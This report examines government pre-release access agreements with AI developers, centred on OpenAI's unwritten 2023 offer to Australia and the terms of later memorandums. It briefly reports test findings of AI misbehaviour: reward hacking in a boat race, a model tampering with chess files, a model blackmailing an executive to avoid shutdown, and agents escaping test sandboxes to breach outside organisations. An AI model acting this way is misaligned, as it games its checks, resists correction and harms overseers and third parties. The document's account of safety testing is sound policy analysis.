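# Government access agreements with AI developers, and OpenAI's 2023 offer to Australia

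## What government access to AI models means

Under a government access agreement, a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) lets a public body examine its models, often before release. The United Kingdom, the United States and Australia each have an institute that does this work. The practice dates from June 2023, when three companies publicly promised the British government such access. In the same month, Australia's industry minister said that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had agreed to let Australian researchers study the company's models before release.

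The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft a contract, write software and look for security flaws in other people's software. This breadth makes a new model hard to judge in advance, because nobody, including the developer, can list everything users will try to do with it.

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model's output is useful. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy or retrain the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell use of the models over the internet, so customers can send text and read the replies but cannot inspect the weights. Other developers publish theirs. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone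 can download, and the US government's testing centre has since assessed it, according to the centre's page at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, so access agreements matter for models with private weights and for any model that is still unreleased.

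An evaluation is a structured test. The tester gives the model a series of tasks, often running each one many times and providing tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and scores the output. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a simulated computer network. Others measure how it behaves when nobody has asked it to misbehave, or how easily a user can get around its refusals.

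### Why governments want their own tests

In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech given in Sydney in July 2026, Australia's assistant technology minister, Charlton, described some results of evaluations. In 2016 OpenAI researchers rewarded a system with points in a boat-racing game, and it collected them by circling a lagoon without ever finishing the race. In a later experiment, a leading model that was losing to a chess engine altered the files that stored the pieces' positions. In a third, a developer gave a model control of a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials. Charlton stressed that the blackmail scenario was artificial and that nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test.

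Charlton used these cases to argue for testing in general. They support government testing less strongly, because developers ran at least two of the three experiments and published unwelcome findings about their own systems.

In an October 2023 speech, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued that governments should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework" (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*). He said that only the developers were testing the safety of AI, that even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that competition gave them a reason to build quickly.

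The point about competition is the stronger of these. A developer that finds a problem late has to choose between fixing it and releasing on time, and outsiders may never learn that there was a choice. The point about understanding is weaker on its own, because an official starts out knowing less about a model than the people who built it. It is stronger when the state knows something the company does not. Testing whether a model could help somebody make a chemical weapon requires people who understand chemical weapons, and many of them work for governments. The US centre's taskforce for this sort of work had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

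Outsiders other than governments could also examine AI models. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that leading AI companies agreed in December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. This only partly addresses the complaint that companies assess their own models, because the companies would hire and pay the auditors.

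### Three things called "access"

Announcements about "access" to AI models can refer to quite different arrangements, and much of the confusion about them comes from mistaking one arrangement for another.

Access for safety testing lets testers assess a particular model, including whether it can help an attacker and whether its safeguards hold. They can do this before or after release, but the results are more useful beforehand, when the developer can still repair the model, add safeguards or delay the release. This matters even more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded. After release, an official can open an account like anyone else, but a government cannot arrange testing before release, or pre-deployment access, by itself.

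Research access is for scientists who want to learn how models of a certain kind behave, or how to test them better. It need not involve the newest model, and there may be no release date to meet. Charlton described two Australian projects of this type, neither of which is meant to assess a forthcoming product. In one, the government's AI Safety Institute and the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, are studying what goes wrong when many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision) interact. In the other, the national science agency CSIRO is studying how people can oversee very capable systems. Altman's 2023 commitment to Australia combined elements of research access and safety testing, because it concerned both researchers and unreleased models.

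Operational access is permission to use a model for government work, especially cyber defence. In 2026, for example, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on security work, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* described a demonstration in Washington for about 50 federal cyber defence staff, followed by briefings for the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The briefings were meant to get the allied governments vetted and signed up. US government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

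That last detail shows that the programme gave its members a tool to use. Axios reported that most companies with such tools were using them to find exploitable flaws in their own systems, and an Australian agency that joined could do the same. Joining would not give it the right to examine OpenAI's next model or any say over its release. An agency can learn a good deal about a model's abilities by using it, and a version with fewer refusals helps, but by then the developer has already decided to supply the product.

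OpenAI made a similar offer of tools to the European Union. According to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*, the European Commission welcomed the offer and contrasted it with the position of Anthropic, which it had met four or five times without yet discussing access. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote to the Commission and the member states about giving defensive tools to "trusted actors".

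A government can have both kinds of relationship with the same company at once, so a headline about a "deal" between them could refer to either. In February 2025 the UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and the wider economy. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company would continue working with the British institute to evaluate AI capabilities.

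### How the practice began

Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give Britain "early or priority access" to models. He said the access was for research and safety purposes, to help build better evaluations and improve understanding of the systems' potential benefits and harms. Sunak also promised £100 million for an expert taskforce and said Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety later that year.

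The wording was ambiguous, because "early" access suggests that officials see a model before the public does, while "priority" access could mean only that they are served first once it is on sale. The speech gave no dates or model names. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share.

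The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day the countries present, including China, published a declaration about the risks of AI. On the second day a smaller group met to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what the group agreed, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. The list includes Australia but not China. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

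In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the outcome a landmark agreement to work together on testing new models before release, and welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen Britain's existing access. The summit statement is more cautious. Participants acknowledged the need to assess new models rigorously before and after deployment, and left developers responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. Governments recognised their "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen, and planned to invest in testing and share results with one another where they could do so securely. No company committed to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

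Even so, the statement changed what governments could reasonably ask for. In a press release at the time, the UK government described it as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe.

Under the statement, governments accepted a role in the outside testing of models "developed within their countries", working "as appropriate" with other governments that had aligned interests and relevant capabilities. None of the ten companies on the list is Australian. Governments remain responsible for protecting their citizens from models deployed in their territory, and under the statement they can expect to receive test results from elsewhere. Australia could therefore expect to be informed of results, but it had no clear role in the testing itself.

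### The institutes and their names

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley. Its first task was to set up the means to test powerful new models, including open-source ones, before they launched, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse. It kept its interest in dangerous capabilities, but Kyle's claim that its work would not change was not quite right. In 2023 the government had given analysing training data for bias as an example of what the institute might do, and in 2025 it ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

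The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced at the time of the Bletchley summit. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, formally established it in 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) reported that by August of that year Altman was promising the institute early access to OpenAI's next model. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop observed that the new name dropped the word "safety" but that the centre's main role seemed more or less the same.

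CAISI took its third name after President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", without changing the legal definition of the technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Its website now uses the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but several of its published assessments still carry the older name.

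CAISI is the main US government contact for companies that want their models tested. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST also gives it the job of assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign government should therefore keep in mind that CAISI advocates for American industry as well as testing models for safety.

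Australia's government acted later, announcing an AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025 and saying it would be operating in early 2026, as MLex (2025) reported. The institute (Australian AISI) is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and has kept its original name. Its general manager, Kate Conroy, was appointed in May 2026, according to AAP's *Cheating, deceiving*. The institute tests models, advises regulators on emerging harms and represents Australian interests abroad, but it is not a regulator. Its technical partners include CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency.

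Charlton told the Sydney forum that the institute had begun testing frontier models in its first month and was already "inside the engine rooms of frontier AI". Charlton did not name a model or developer, or explain how much the testers could see, so the phrase is hard to assess. The speech was more specific about agreements that Australia signed in May 2026 with the British and Canadian institutes, which cover testing methods, expertise and intelligence about risks. These agreements are valuable to a new institute, but they are not the same as access to a developer's unreleased model, which depends on the developer's consent unless the law requires it.

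The institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Australia is a founding member. According to Australia's AI Safety Institute, members run joint tests, and Australia has taken part in tests of how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud.

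### The working parts of an agreement

The value of a promise of access depends on its terms, the depth of access, the test and what happens to the results.

The terms of an access agreement determine which models it covers, when testers receive them and whether the developer's commitments can be enforced. The Australian institute works with developers under memorandums of understanding, which are signed statements of shared intentions that usually create no legal duties. A memorandum can still be useful because it sets out whom each side should contact and what to expect, but it offers little recourse if a developer decides to skip a test.

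Depth of access is how much of the model the evaluator can reach. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect or alter the weights and the model's internal activity. Between these, a developer can supply a safeguards-off model, a version without the usual refusals and filters, so that testers can measure capabilities those safeguards would normally hide. Two governments with identically worded agreements could learn very different amounts if the developer gives them different depths of access.

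Testing a model well takes time, staff and skill. A model may fail a task because it is incapable of it, or because the evaluator gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and a government that does it badly will tend to conclude that a model is safer than it is.

Somebody has to receive the test results and be able to act on them. Testers may be allowed to share them only with the developer, or also with other governments or the public. At Bletchley, governments planned to share results with countries where a model would be deployed, but did not say what should happen if a test went badly, or whether the developer would then have to delay the release.

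## OpenAI's 2023 offer to Australia and what came of it

Sam Altman visited Australia in June 2023, at the end of a world tour on which he met legislators and called for AI regulation. The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, reported that he had a 40-minute meeting with Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science. Public knowledge of Altman's commitment comes from Husic's remarks to journalists afterwards.

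### The minister's account

Husic gave the fullest account of the offer in *Interview with Kirsten Aiken, ABC's The Business*, a television interview recorded during the visit. Asked what Altman's pitch had been, Husic said Altman was prepared to work with governments on regulation and had conceded that he would not always trust ChatGPT. Husic then said he had asked for Australian scientists and researchers to be able to engage with OpenAI and better understand its models, "particularly before the release of new generations of ChatGPT", and that Altman had "agreed to that".

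Husic used firmer language elsewhere. The Sizzle quoted him as claiming to have "secured a commitment" from OpenAI to make its models available to Australia's researchers and to involve them before new generations came out. Making a model available means letting researchers use it, whereas they can engage with a company just by attending a briefing.

Altman spoke publicly about testing during the same visit, but in much broader terms. According to Startup Daily's *Sam Altman, the guy behind ChatGPT, reckons AI won’t take ALL our jobs*, he told a Melbourne audience about discussions of an international agency for very powerful AI. The discussions covered licences for developers and tests during training, after training and before deployment. His remarks are consistent with what Husic said Altman had agreed to, but do not confirm it. Unlike a promise to Australia, a global testing regime would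 also bind OpenAI's competitors.

OpenAI does not appear to have published any statement about the commitment, and no letter or signed document has surfaced. Altman gave an interview to The Australian, a national newspaper, but The Sizzle found little new in it and wanted "more detail on this so-called commitment". The trade reporter Brandon How spoke to Husic after the meeting, and his article, *Husic wants AI regulation ‘fit for Australian purpose’*, led with the minister's views on regulation. The commitment was therefore oral, and only the minister who had asked for it described it in public.

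Aiken also asked how Husic weighed Altman's self-interest in OpenAI against his stated desire to restrict how people used it. Husic called this "a very valid point" that the government had to bear in mind. He said ministers would listen to industry, including Altman, but would "have to make a call ultimately as a government" about the rules.

That was a sensible answer about regulation, but it did not address access. Husic was holding a public consultation on AI rules, and one option was to ban the technology in high-risk settings. An informal offer to researchers at such a time requires very little of a company and makes it look cooperative. OpenAI may still have meant it, since outside experts can find faults that a developer would want to fix. But a minister who took the question about self-interest seriously had good reason to get the offer in writing.

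### What the promise left open

Husic did not say which researchers would take part or who would choose them. "Scientists and researchers" could mean staff at CSIRO, university academics or officials with security clearances, and these groups would study different things. If OpenAI chose them, it could keep the promise by inviting a few academics it already knew.

It was almost as unclear which models the offer covered. ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI regularly changes the models that run it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, before the meeting. If "new generations" included every major new model, the promise applied to GPT-4o and o1, both released in 2024. If it meant only the next whole-numbered version, the promise did not apply until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, three months after Husic left the portfolio.

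"Before the release" does not specify how early researchers would get access. Given six months, they could find a problem in time for OpenAI to retrain the model, but in an afternoon they could do little more than watch a demonstration. Husic did not indicate whether they would use a chat window, receive a version without safeguards or see any of the model's internal workings.

Husic also did not say what researchers would have to keep secret, what they could do with their findings, or whether OpenAI would have to respond to them. A company will normally want outsiders to keep quiet about an unreleased product, but academics need to publish, and a minister may want to warn the public. Without agreed terms, Australian researchers could have found a serious flaw and had no right to tell their government.

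This is normal for a first conversation between a minister and a chief executive. Officials usually settle such details afterwards, but there is no public sign that they did so in this case.

### Two years without an institute

Husic attended the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and signed its declaration for Australia. In a radio interview from the summit (*Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*), Lane reminded him of his meeting with Altman and pressed him on why Australia was taking so long to act. He did not mention the commitment on early access to OpenAI's models. He said that while Britain and the United States were setting up safety institutes, Australia had a responsible AI network, run through CSIRO, that brought together industry, academia and governments.

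The omission proves little, because Lane was asking about legislation and the interview was short. Husic's descriptions of the institutes and the network are more informative. He said the British and American institutes would get researchers to look at companies' models, while the Australian network looked for ways to make AI safer and more trustworthy. He also said the government would examine "safety testing of AI locally", which suggests that Australia had no such programme yet.

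Two months later the Australian Government published its first full answer to the consultation, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). Submitters had broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough, and many had called for testing before release, including by outsiders. The government said it would consider specific obligations for frontier models. In the meantime it would keep working with international partners on testing them, because Australian businesses could build foreign models into their own products.

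This was a reasonable position for a country without a frontier developer, but it left Australia dependent on other countries' testers. The government's immediate priority was mandatory safeguards for AI in high-risk settings, where harm could be difficult or impossible to reverse. A regulator can write rules for AI in surgery or self-driving cars without seeing an unreleased model, so this work gave officials little reason to follow up Altman's offer.

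The bodies Husic created were advisory. FST Media reported that an expert group on AI first met on 2 February 2024 and would remain in place until 30 June. Its job was to help design the safeguards. Husic said it was imperative that the sophisticated models underlying high-risk systems be "transparent and well tested", but testing models was not part of the group's job.

In May 2024 Australia signed the Seoul Declaration, which came out of a second international AI summit. In *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, a press release about Senate hearings that year, Australians for AI Safety described the declaration as a commitment to "create or expand" AI safety institutes and complained that Husic had not said how Australia would do so. Senator Pocock objected that the minister kept creating temporary advisory bodies instead of a lasting institute. After hearing what Canada and Britain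 spent on theirs, he said a similar sum "seems very doable to me". Microsoft's Lee Hickin also told the hearings that Australia needed to be represented in the international network of institutes.

The government later read the declaration the same way the advocacy group had. Announcing the institute with Tim Ayres, Husic's successor, Assistant Minister Charlton said that Australia had committed at Seoul to establish one.

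In November 2024, after the hearings, the Senate committee recommended that the government treat general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT, as high-risk, Startup Daily reported. The Australian Government (2026) did not table its response until 1 April 2026. By April 2025, Australia was the only signatory that had yet to meet its Seoul commitments, according to The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025).

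Husic left the ministry in May 2025. Later that year he blamed "hard heads" in the Treasury for limiting Australia's technology development and called for an AI Act, InnovationAus reported. The outlet noted that his own two-year consultation had yet to deliver anything enforceable.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the charity Good Ancestors responded with a statement, which Journal of Cyber Policy carried as *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia’s AI Safety Deficit* (2025). It pointed out that the British institute had found several ways around the model's refusals, including one that got past every layer of protection and that OpenAI was patching. Australia had no institute to do such work. The contrast was real, though Good Ancestors had every reason to stress it because it was campaigning for an Australian institute. OpenAI had made a promise to Britain in the same month as its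 promise to Australia.

### OpenAI's return in 2025

By then, OpenAI was in regular contact with the Australian government, mostly about investment and the use of its products. Officials at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2025) offered to meet OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 3 June. The company's lobbyist also sought a meeting for Kwon with Ayres to discuss OpenAI for Countries, a programme for building data centres and supplying customised versions of ChatGPT.

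Ayres met OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, at the end of June. In its brief for the meeting, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) suggested questions about productivity, government use of AI and what would persuade OpenAI to build data centres in Australia. It listed agriculture, disaster management, education and healthcare as possible areas of collaboration. None of the suggested questions was about testing models before release, and Altman's commitment does not appear in the readable parts of the brief.

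The main subject was an economic blueprint that OpenAI was about to publish. In it, OpenAI (2025) urged Australia to abandon a "wait and see" approach to AI. The department's summary listed ten proposals, including tax incentives for businesses that adopted AI, reform of government purchasing and investment in data centres. The proposal closest to safety testing was a plan to make Australia a trusted regional hub for AI standards and investment.

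The government also courted OpenAI, which announced a Sydney office in August after sustained overtures, according to Capital Brief's *How Labor and CBA enticed OpenAI to Australian shores*. Capital Brief also reported that Charlton had spent a week that month pitching Australia to AI companies and had held talks with a senior OpenAI executive about hosting data centres.

Australian officials knew that Britain had covered both investment and safety in one agreement with OpenAI. The Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief* (2025), prepared for Finance Minister Katy Gallagher's September meeting with Kwon, described the memorandum that Britain had signed with OpenAI in July. The non-binding memorandum covered infrastructure, public services and the sharing of OpenAI's technical information with UK AISI. The readable text of the brief does not suggest that Australia ask for the same,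 although the department blacked out some of its advice.

OpenAI did talk to Australian officials about the safety of its products. In October its Australian policy representative, Kate Pounder, sent Ayres's office a paper on parental controls and protections for users under 18, and offered a briefing from the company's product safety team. OpenAI had also briefed Julie Inman-Grant, Australia's online safety regulator. This information was useful to officials responsible for children's safety online, but it was no substitute for testing the safeguards.

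On 5 December the company launched OpenAI for Australia. It had signed a memorandum of understanding with the data centre operator NEXTDC, and Ayres welcomed the resulting plan for a $7 billion data centre in Sydney. OpenAI also promised AI training for more than 1.2 million workers and small businesses, as well as credits and mentoring for start-ups. The only reference to safety in the draft announcement it sent to ministers' offices was an offer of workshops for those start-ups. OpenAI made no provision for Australian researchers to examine its models, although the government had announced a safety institute ten days earlier.

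### The institute arrives

The government announced the Australian AISI on 25 November 2025, about 18 months after the Seoul summit and more than two years after Husic's meeting with Altman. Information Age reported that it would monitor AI risks, make sure companies complied with Australian law and advise on where legislation needed updating. The government committed $29.9 million to it, according to Climate Control News.

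Preparations were still at an early stage. In its submission *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), the industry department asked ministers to note its approach by 8 December so work could progress. Another copy released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) linked the announcement to Australia's commitments at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits.

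At about the same time, the government dropped plans for a permanent AI advisory body, which the 2024–25 budget had funded, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). The body would have been another source of outside scrutiny, drawing advice from civil society, industry and academics. It would not necessarily have tested models, but it might have asked what had happened to the offer to let researchers do so.

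### Did Australia ever get access?

There appears to be no public evidence that Australian researchers examined an unreleased OpenAI model because of the 2023 commitment. Some could still have done so under a confidentiality agreement, or OpenAI could have invited individual academics without telling the government.

Documents released under freedom of information law cannot settle whether anything came of the offer. The largest set, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers contacts between OpenAI and ministers' offices from May 2025 to February 2026, but any follow-up to the meeting with Altman would most likely date from the second half of 2023. The department also withheld dozens of pages, many under exemptions for confidential and commercially valuable information. One would expect it to use the same exemptions for the terms of an access agreement.

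The papers are better evidence about priorities. If the commitment had been active in June 2025, a brief preparing the new industry minister to meet OpenAI would have been a natural place to mention it. The blacked-out passages might mention it, but the suggested questions are fully legible and concern other matters.

### Why so little came of it

Part of the explanation is that the promise was vague. OpenAI could release one model after another without clearly breaking its word, and researchers who wanted access had no application process. The promise was also oral, so once Husic left office, his successor had no known text to hold the company to.

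But the promise to Britain was hardly more precise, and British testers went on to examine GPT-5. From the start, Britain had a funded taskforce, soon followed by an institute, whose staff could request a model and make good use of it. Australia had neither, so the lack of a body to receive access better explains why its government did not test models before release.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had more to lose by letting its promise to Britain lapse. Sunak had announced that promise himself and was about to host a summit on the subject. Britain may have got better treatment because it was more important to the company, and an Australian institute set up in 2023 might have waited a long time for access to its first model.

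Australia also had people who could have begun the work. Husic had asked for access for scientists and researchers, and CSIRO and the universities employed plenty of them. Soroush Pour, a witness at the 2024 Senate hearings, ran Harmony Intelligence, a company with staff in Australia and the United States that evaluated frontier models. A few such specialists could have studied a model remotely under a simple contract. But they could not have made it government policy to ask for access to one, and there is little sign that anyone in government did so after June 2023. Australia did not have both a written agreement with a frontier developer and an institute of its own until 2026, when Ayres and Charlton's *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* announced a signed memorandum with that company.

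## The legal form and terms of the agreements

Altman's 2023 offer to Australia had no written text, but Anthropic and Australia signed a memorandum on 1 April 2026. In Australian and English law, a written agreement is a contract only if the parties intend to create legal relations, so officials who want to avoid a contract add a sentence disclaiming that intention. Some agreements between governments and developers also offer much less than their announcements suggest.

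### What Australia signed

The Australian Government (2026) published the memorandum in full. Most of it concerns start-ups, data centres, skills and the use of AI in the public service. The safety section has two clauses. One provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety and security institutions, including the Australian AISI, to promote a shared understanding of emerging capabilities and risks. In the other, Anthropic undertakes to "explore opportunities" to expand in Australia and to work with Australian research institutions, including on AI safety.

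Neither clause gives anyone access to a model. The memorandum does not mention evaluations, testing or a model's release. The word "access" appears once, in a clause about local industry and researchers benefiting from Anthropic's infrastructure.

Technical exchanges appear in a list of ways in which the parties "intend to cooperate", so Anthropic has at most stated an intention to hold some, with no number, date or subject specified. Some of the other wording is firmer. For example, Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's published expectations on data centres. But none of this is enforceable, because the closing paragraph disclaims legal effect. That paragraph also allows the parties to make separate arrangements on particular subjects, but does not oblige them to.

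Anthropic described the memorandum more generously in its announcement. It called the commitment to work with the Australian AISI central to the memorandum, and said it would share findings about its models and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". It added that this "mirrors" its arrangements with institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, where early access had helped governments form an independent view of AI. Anthropic did not promise Australia early access, although someone reading quickly would conclude that it had.

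The gap may have an innocent explanation. A joint evaluation is one kind of collaboration, so the announcement may describe what both sides intended, and an unpublished arrangement may set out the details. Anthropic would also be embarrassed to refuse evaluations it had publicly promised. But a joint evaluation does not require access before release, because testers can run one on a model that is already on sale. On the timing of access, Australia got less in writing in 2026 than Husic said he had obtained orally in 2023.

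### Who sees which model, and when

An access agreement should first identify the parties. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the most detailed of the published texts, names the technology secretary, acting on behalf of the Crown, and Google LLC, the American company that owns the laboratory. Including the owner is sensible because a laboratory needs its owner's approval to keep its commitments.

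Knowing who will take part on the government's side is just as important. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, its May 2026 announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST said evaluators from across government may participate. A developer that expects to deal with a measurement laboratory may withhold material if it does not know which other agencies will see it.

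A statement of purpose limits what the government can do with what it learns. Britain's memorandums with developers cover public services and economic growth as well as security, so the department that learns about a model's weaknesses may also be considering buying it. The Google DeepMind memorandum partly addresses this by stating that participation will neither help nor harm the company in future procurement. According to NIST, the American agreements are meant to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" as well as to serve safety. If an agreement doesn't state its purpose, the developer has to guess whether it is helping with a safety test, a purchasing decision or an intelligence assessment.

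The agreement also has to define the models it covers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the August 2024 announcement of the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, refers to "major new models". The Google DeepMind memorandum refers to "its frontier models". Neither document defines its phrase, so in practice the developer decides whether an upgrade is major enough to be covered.

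Even with a clear list of models, testers might examine one version of a model while the public gets another, a risk that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, called "bait-and-switch" in *Safety first?* (2024). It warned that small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and override its safety features. A developer could create this mismatch without bad intent, because it will often keep adjusting a model until launch. An agreement can reduce the problem by requiring the developer to identify the version it gave testers, disclose later changes and let testers repeat their tests if the changes are large.

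Some event must then trigger access. A requirement to give access before public release works badly when a company releases a model in stages. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Under such a requirement, Anthropic could have argued that it did not yet have to give testers access, although outside organisations were already using the model. Developers can also use a new model internally for months before releasing it. A better trigger would be the first use by anyone outside the team developing and testing the model.

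In February 2024, companies that had agreed to British testing wanted to know how long the tests would take and urged the institute to speed up, China Daily reported, citing the Financial Times. A company planning a launch cannot wait indefinitely for an answer, but testers also need a guaranteed minimum time. None of the published memorandums sets a notice period or a minimum time for testing.

The Google DeepMind memorandum as a whole lasts 36 months from the last signature, or until about the end of 2028. The other published texts have no end date. An expiry date at least forces officials to reopen the terms, and models change a great deal in three years, so an open-ended agreement is not necessarily more generous.

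The agreement should also specify the depth of access. Google DeepMind promises UK AISI "priority technical access", the clearest commitment to access in any of the published texts, but the phrase is still ambiguous. In the same memorandum, Google DeepMind promises British scientists "priority access" to tools such as AlphaGenome, which it had already announced, so "priority" cannot by itself mean "before release". "Technical" suggests more than an ordinary customer account, but the memorandum does not specify what.

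### Secrets, ownership, money and damage

Developers want secrecy, and testers also have good reasons for it, because a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker. A confidentiality clause should therefore state what is secret, for how long, and who else, such as another ministry or an ally, officials may tell in an emergency.

None of the four published memorandums has a confidentiality clause, though the Google DeepMind text covers personal data. British ministers nevertheless treat the work as confidential. Asked in January 2026 whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) republishes the exchange from parliamentary records. Britain presumably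 has other, unpublished terms with the developers. All three of its memorandums allow for such terms because they are "without prejudice" to binding agreements.

Intellectual property clauses settle who owns the tests and their results. A test can lose its value once a developer has the questions because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out, a company can train a model on the evaluation's data to improve its score. An institute that tests models therefore needs to own its questions and to stop the developer from training on them, including on whatever testers type into the model. Ownership is harder to settle when the work is joint. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* said that the company and NIST would develop shared datasets and methods for testing. If they have not agreed who owns these, NIST may later need Microsoft's permission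 to use them on a competitor's model.

Publication terms determine who may report the findings and whether the developer can edit or delay them. A second British memorandum with Google DeepMind, which covers only research, provides for joint publications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Joint publication suits a scientific project, but it would suit a safety test less well because the company would co-author the findings on its own product.

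Large tests are expensive because they use a lot of paid model output, particularly when an agent works on a task for hours and testers repeat the task many times. The Google DeepMind memorandum creates no financial commitments on either side, so the company does not have to supply this output free. A well-funded institute can pay for it, but the Australian AISI has a much smaller budget, and free use of the model during testing might be worth more to it than a well-drafted statement of principles.

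Liability terms determine who pays when a test does damage. ITPro reported that Anthropic had admitted that agents escaped test environments and breached outside organisations. The victim of such a breach would not be a party to any memorandum and could sue under ordinary law, and the government and the developer would then have to argue about who was responsible. The developer could also be harmed if its secrets leaked from a government computer. None of the published texts covers either event, so both sides are likely to be too cautious, with the developer restricting access and the institute avoiding its most realistic tests.

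Finally, an agreement should include terms for ending it. Because the published memorandums are not binding, either side can stop cooperating at any time without giving notice or a reason. British testers experienced this in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give them Mythos 5.1 before launch. ITPro could not establish why, and the company did not reply to its questions. An exit clause could have required a month's notice and a written explanation, though it could not have forced Anthropic to continue. It could also cover the return or deletion of confidential material that testers still hold when cooperation stops.

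### What is public and what is not

Britain and Australia publish their memorandums. The United States has announced its agreements in press releases but does not appear to have published their texts, so the public cannot read the agreements that contain the firmest commitments to access.

In the 2024 release, NIST said that each memorandum established a framework for the US institute to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". Nothing in the published British or Australian texts is as direct. According to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was happy to have agreed to "pre-release testing of our future models".

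The American terms have since changed. NIST said in May 2026 that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST did not say which terms were new. It disclosed that the agreements support testing in classified environments, and that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, though it is unclear whether they are required to.

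It is also unclear whether the American agreements are binding. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the 2024 memorandums as not legally binding, as memorandums usually are, but NIST did not address this in its release. For the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST used only the word "agreements", which could mean a memorandum or a contract.

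| Agreement | Is the text public? | Access to models | Duration | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
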